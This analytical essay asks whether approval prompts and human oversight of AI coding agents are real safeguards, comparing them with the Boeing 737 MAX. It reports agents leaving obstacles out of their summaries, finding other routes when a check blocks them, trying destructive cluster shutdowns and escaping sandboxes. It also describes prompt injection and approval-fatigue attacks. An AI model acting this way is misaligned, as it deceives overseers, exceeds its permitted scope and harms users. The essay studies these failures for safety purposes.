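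The length of a turn also affects whether a person can stop the agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so Claude would finish more than half of all turns before a person who needs 60 seconds to notice a problem and reach the controls could act. Very long turns are hard to supervise for a different reason. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few people watch a screen closely for that long. According to a later analysis by Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is a long time to watch for something that rarely happens.

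Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". The Decoder points out that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, make similar arguments. All three companies sell agents. Anthropic's evidence included an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours. That is hard to compare with a 45-minute run, because METR measures how long a person would work and Anthropic measures how long Claude works. A 50% failure rate on such tasks is also a good reason for users to keep checking.

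Auto mode has since become the default in Claude Code, so newcomers now start with few approval prompts. Users in the study typically moved toward automatic approval as they gained experience, and had time to learn what a run looks like when it goes wrong. Newcomers have none of that experience. The automatic check blocks many dangerous actions, but newcomers may be slow to recognize the ones it misses.

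Vorwerck (2026), in the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This is mostly because Claude asks for permission less often, so it is not evidence that people press stop less. The code editor Cursor has a similar automatic reviewer, and it interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats in that mode. When the reviewer blocks an action, Cursor's agent often finds another way to continue, so the user may never have a reason to look.

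Vorwerck interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they are probably more satisfied than most. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. If someone with four sessions looks at each for a minute in turn, each session goes unwatched for three minutes at a time, long enough for the agent in the earlier illustration to delete 90 files.

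Zhou also started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. Nobody was supervising it in the usual sense, and a stop button would have been useless to someone asleep, but Zhou could still reject the pull requests. Reviewing that kind of output afterwards can replace watching the agent, provided that it can't do anything irreversible while it works. Nuro's engineers reduce that risk by forbidding the most dangerous commands in their settings.

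Some of these users go back to approving actions one at a time where a mistake would be hard to undo. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, a software company, checks each step by hand when Claude can change live infrastructure. He said he weighs the time saved against what the agent might get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be". Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These engineers decide in advance where they could not step in quickly enough, which is more dependable than relying on themselves to notice a mistake in time.

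### When the agent's report is the first sign

A person who returns at the end of a run usually starts by reading the agent's summary. If the summary leaves out a problem, they may see no sign of trouble and so have no reason to start responding.

OpenAI found in November 2026 that this kind of omission had become more common in its newest models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked the work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section titled "Blocker Deception". A user who relies on the summary is misled whether or not the model was in any sense trying to deceive.

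The models did about as well as their predecessor on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) was not reassured by the similar scores because he expects such tests to become more misleading as the challenge grows. Fewer improper actions clearly help someone supervising an agent, but less complete reports make the remaining problems harder to find.

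Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent meets an obstacle in 10 of every 100 runs. If it mentions 8 of them, the user receives 92 reports that describe no problem, and 2 of those are wrong. If a newer version mentions only 6, the user receives 94 such reports, and 4 are wrong. The user sees fewer reported obstacles and could easily conclude that the agent has improved. Reading the reports more carefully would not correct this mistake, because they leave out the obstacles the agent didn't mention.

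OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. Developers who use the same models through other software would have to write similar instructions themselves.

A more general protection is to check the summary against records that the agent did not write, such as a database's own log or the output of a test that the developer runs separately. Garner Health collects telemetry, data that software records automatically as it runs, and Magnussen told Vorwerck that this is part of why the company feels confident about its agents. A log can show a deletion that a summary omits, but to interrupt the agent in time, somebody has to be reading the log, or a program has to send an alert from it, before the first irreversible step.

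## Whether the comparison holds

The same four-premise argument can be made against Boeing's safety assessment and against approval prompts. If all four premises are true of a system, the claim that it is safe is too optimistic.

| Premise | 737 MAX in 2017 | AI agents with approval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The claim of safety counts on a person's response | True | True where the user has little other protection |
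| The company assumed that response instead of measuring it under realistic conditions | True | True of most companies, and now only partly true of Anthropic |
| Measured responses fall well short | True, though on only three flights | True in every published test |
| Nothing else reliably prevents the harm | True | True for a small share of actions |

The conclusion doesn't need the premise about measurement, because a claim that depends on a response people don't give is too optimistic even if somebody measured the response carefully. But the missing measurement helps explain why nobody noticed the problem, and it affects how much blame the company deserves.

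### Credit without a certificate

Boeing counted on pilots' response when it assigned a hazard class to a false MCAS command. No authority certifies coding agents this way, and nobody assigns a hazard class to a deleted folder or states in a safety assessment that a developer's refusal will stand in for a backup. AI companies also make looser claims than Boeing did, and they warn that their safeguards can fail. But people can rely on a human response without certification. A developer who gives an agent the password to a live database because it will ask before each command has, like Boeing, accepted weaker protection in the expectation that a person will step in.

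In some fields the law gives formal credit for human involvement. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. The European Union's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green points out that, read literally, such a rule no longer applies once there is any nominal human involvement. An official could therefore exempt decisions from the restriction by approving every recommendation unread, even though the outcomes would be the same without the official.

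The UK's data protection regulator rejects that reading and says that a rubber stamp doesn't count. Seven of the 41 documents also require "meaningful" human input, but Green found that none of the seven defines the term. These policies mostly concern courts, police and welfare offices, so they offer little direct evidence about coding agents. But they show that lawmakers can credit a person's involvement without asking how often the person catches a mistake.

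### Tests with and without foreknowledge

Boeing tested pilots' responses to a false MCAS command, but without the alarms that would come with one. JATR stressed that a test pilot has "precise foreknowledge" of the malfunction.

Anthropic's study was much more realistic in this respect, because the testers did not know that a dangerous command was coming. A comparable test of MCAS would have given airline crews a false sensor reading, with the stick shaker and every alert, during what they thought was a routine simulator session. Boeing's conditions made pilots look better than they would be in service. Anthropic's testers may have looked worse than they would be in real use, because they had nothing of their own at stake.

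Each result also suited the company that produced it. Boeing kept its single-sensor design, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Outsiders therefore have good reason to repeat the study, although a modest bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Anthropic can fairly answer that, unlike Boeing, it acted on evidence of a problem. Boeing's engineers recorded a pilot response time of more than ten seconds in 2012, and the company later gave MCAS more power. Anthropic published an unflattering figure for a safeguard it had called safe, and a week later it began to replace that safeguard as the default. This is a strong reply to the charge that Anthropic still relies on an untested assumption for routine commands, but it doesn't help companies that have published no such figure.

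Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The study also didn't test that kind of review.

Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The person therefore takes over just after the agent has repeatedly tried actions the check flagged as dangerous. A user who understands this may review actions much more carefully than the testers did, but Anthropic has published no catch rate for these prompts either.

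### Waiting for an answer

Investigators could compare the MAX crews' responses with Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. AI companies rarely, if ever, say what share of dangerous actions they expect users to refuse, so the catch rates have no equivalent figure to be compared with. Even in the best published result, people missed about a third of dangerous actions, so it is hard to call this safeguard safe if little else protects the user.

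People who answer an agent's prompts have a large advantage over the MAX crews, because the harm has not begun and the agent will wait. The comparison would fail if time were the main difficulty, but people who approved dangerous actions in the tests had not run out of time. In Yan's study, participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. The assistant could not continue until they answered, yet they allowed about 40% of the actions that went beyond its tasks.

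Developers feel pressure to finish their work even when an approval prompt has no deadline. When a user lets the agent run without asking, they again have limited time to stop a mistake, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw was deleting her email.

Unlike the MAX pilots, whose sensors failed by accident, approvers also face attackers who can design a request so that a tired person will approve it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

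#### Users without a pilot's training

Airline pilots train for years and take regular proficiency checks, while almost anyone can install a coding agent. This difference makes relying on users look worse. If trained crews with memorized procedures could not give the assumed response, a company needs more evidence before it counts on people without that preparation.

Users have an advantage over most MAX pilots, who had never heard of MCAS, because a prompt shows users the command the agent would run. This helps only those who can understand the command. Training more users would probably help, but not enough by itself. Green cites research in which people continued to rely too heavily on automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to verify the results.

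Practice at overseeing automation may even make people worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an automated system get less practice at that work and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The evidence for AI agents is thin. Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is self-reported, and some concerns other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's study fits their argument, but a decline within one session is more likely to be fatigue than lost skill.

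### Harm that only the user could stop

The best objection to the comparison is that most of what an AI agent does is harmless or easy to undo, whereas in the MAX little except the pilots stood between a false sensor reading and a crash. Anthropic's scale for grading harm runs from 0, for a reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database rates a 7. If nearly every action rates near 0, approvers don't have to be nearly as reliable as pilots.

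However, agents take so many actions that rare ones still add up. In an invented example, 10,000 developers each use an agent that takes 500 actions a day, and one action in a million would destroy something nobody could recover. The agents would attempt five such actions a day. If each one brought up a prompt and people refused 13.6%, about four a day would go ahead. If a check blocked 89% instead, about one would go ahead every two days.

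Agents sometimes attempt such things. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, groups of programs that run together on a computing cluster. Claude had also prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands.

A prompt for an action like this can look much the same as any other. Salerno and colleagues suggest that companies show in the prompt whether the action can be undone. This would help a developer decide which requests to check carefully.

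Other safeguards can stop the harm, and some have improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the automatic check for two weeks by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and the share of Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file it will read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against an OpenAI model in Codex with automatic review, 5.83% succeeded, though OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who would adapt their methods to the current models.

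Simon Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than constant approvals, but he wants more independent confirmation. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files before running the tests. The fetch command would steal the user's data, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent that. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

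Isolation can fail too. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which leading models reliably escaped from sandboxes that had common configuration mistakes.

When an agent works in a sound sandbox on files with a backup, the user is usually not the only safeguard against harm. The user is nearly the only safeguard when an agent can change a live system and the developer relies on approving each command. That arrangement most resembles the MAX, and the argument against relying on the person is nearly as strong there as it is for the MAX.

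### Replacing routine prompts with automatic checks

If the argument holds for some agents, their users need another form of protection. One option is to have a program review routine actions instead of asking people about them.

The automatic check did far better than people in Anthropic's study. It also protects people who would otherwise have no safeguard. Resilient Cyber argues that auto mode should be compared with turning the permission checks off, as many developers do. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers to do that. Since mid-May, the check has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Boeing's redesign similarly has the flight control computers compare the two sensors before a pilot has to notice anything.

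The main weakness is that the same kind of check reviews everybody's actions. An attacker who finds a command it reliably misses can use it against many users at once, whereas careless people make somewhat different mistakes.

Resilient Cyber describes a gap that such an attacker could use. By default, auto mode let the agent install the packages on a project's own list, so it would not stop an attack through a package that someone had secretly altered. In one such attack, people downloaded the altered packages nearly 47,000 times in 46 minutes. But a person would probably have approved the installation too, because the command looks routine. For routine commands, then, the evidence favors the check, as long as companies keep their sandboxes and backups.

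### Saving people for rare decisions

A company can also consult people much less often, and only about actions that are consequential or hard to judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft recommended this in a response to a US government consultation. Amazon's service for building agents makes a related distinction. It asks the user to confirm simple actions but returns control to a person when somebody has to change the details or add information the agent lacks.

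*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. It compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, and argues that the busier guard can be less safe. As an invented example, suppose that agents attempt 10 dangerous actions in a month. The busy guard refers all 10 among thousands of others, and its exhausted reviewer refuses one. The selective guard refers only six, but its reviewer is fresh and refuses five, so it stops more dangerous actions even though it misses four.

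The result depends on how much attention improves when prompts are rarer, and the paper's results come from modeling, not tests on people. Yan's study gives a reason for doubt, because people who had to decide on only ten of the 18 actions blocked no more of the overreaching ones than people who decided on all 18. But a fall from 18 prompts to ten is much smaller than a fall from 500 to five.

Reducing the number of prompts may therefore need to be combined with other measures. Mitchell and colleagues, who also regard expert attention as scarce, suggest that people write down their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't steer them. They also suggest reviewing related actions together, enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks, and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits if the action goes ahead. A developer who wants a test fixed and must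 also judge how the agent fixes it is both reviewer and beneficiary.

This position best fits actions that are both dangerous and hard for a program to judge, because a person may know what the user meant or how important a file is. Anthropic's advice on production changes is a version of it.

### Keeping approval for accountability

Some people would keep human approval even if it caught very few mistakes. Someone with the authority to allow a consequential action should have approved it and be able to explain why. Whether to spend money or post in the user's name is also the user's choice, however safe the action is. A program that blocks bad purchases can't take responsibility for the ones it allows. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way.

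But the person who approves an action may have had little control over it. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading instrument.

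Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the vehicle's built-in automatic braking. When Elish wrote, the safety driver, who may have been watching a video, was the one facing possible criminal charges.

The concept doesn't fit every accident. Software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in patients in the 1980s, and the manufacturer got the blame. The machine's operators could not see that anything had gone wrong, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story became widely known.

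The MAX fits only in part. Many people blamed the crews, but the crews did make mistakes, and the investigations also exposed Boeing's assumptions.

Approval prompts could fit the concept better, because each click leaves a record that a named person allowed the action. After a loss, a company could point to that record even if the prompt did not show what the command would delete.

Green found the same shift of blame in government. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the way officers had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that human oversight lets officials justify adopting a flawed tool and then blame the people overseeing it when it fails. He would still hold operators partly responsible, depending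 on whether the tool was fit for use and whether anyone could reasonably have checked its results.

Green's evidence comes mostly from people who judge predictions, such as a defendant's risk of arrest. A developer can often find out what a command will do before it runs, so Green's pessimism may not fully apply to developers. Some officials also do better than Green's general conclusion suggests. One evaluation that Green cites found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

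Green's rule on proof carries over more easily. Under it, anyone who proposes human oversight must first show that it works, by testing it on ordinary people in a laboratory and then on the professionals who will use it, and must keep monitoring it after adoption. JATR similarly asked manufacturers to validate a pilot response time for each failure.

Accountability is therefore a good reason to ask for approval, but approval shouldn't count as protection until Anthropic's advice on production changes has been tested with engineers who run live systems. Testers would plant dangerous changes among the real ones and count how many the engineers refused, with a safeguard to stop any planted change from running if approved.

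Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in this way during ordinary work, so that missing one could prompt a break or more training. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that employers could use to judge staff. A company could reduce that risk by recording only the whole team's catch rate, which is the figure a safety case needs.
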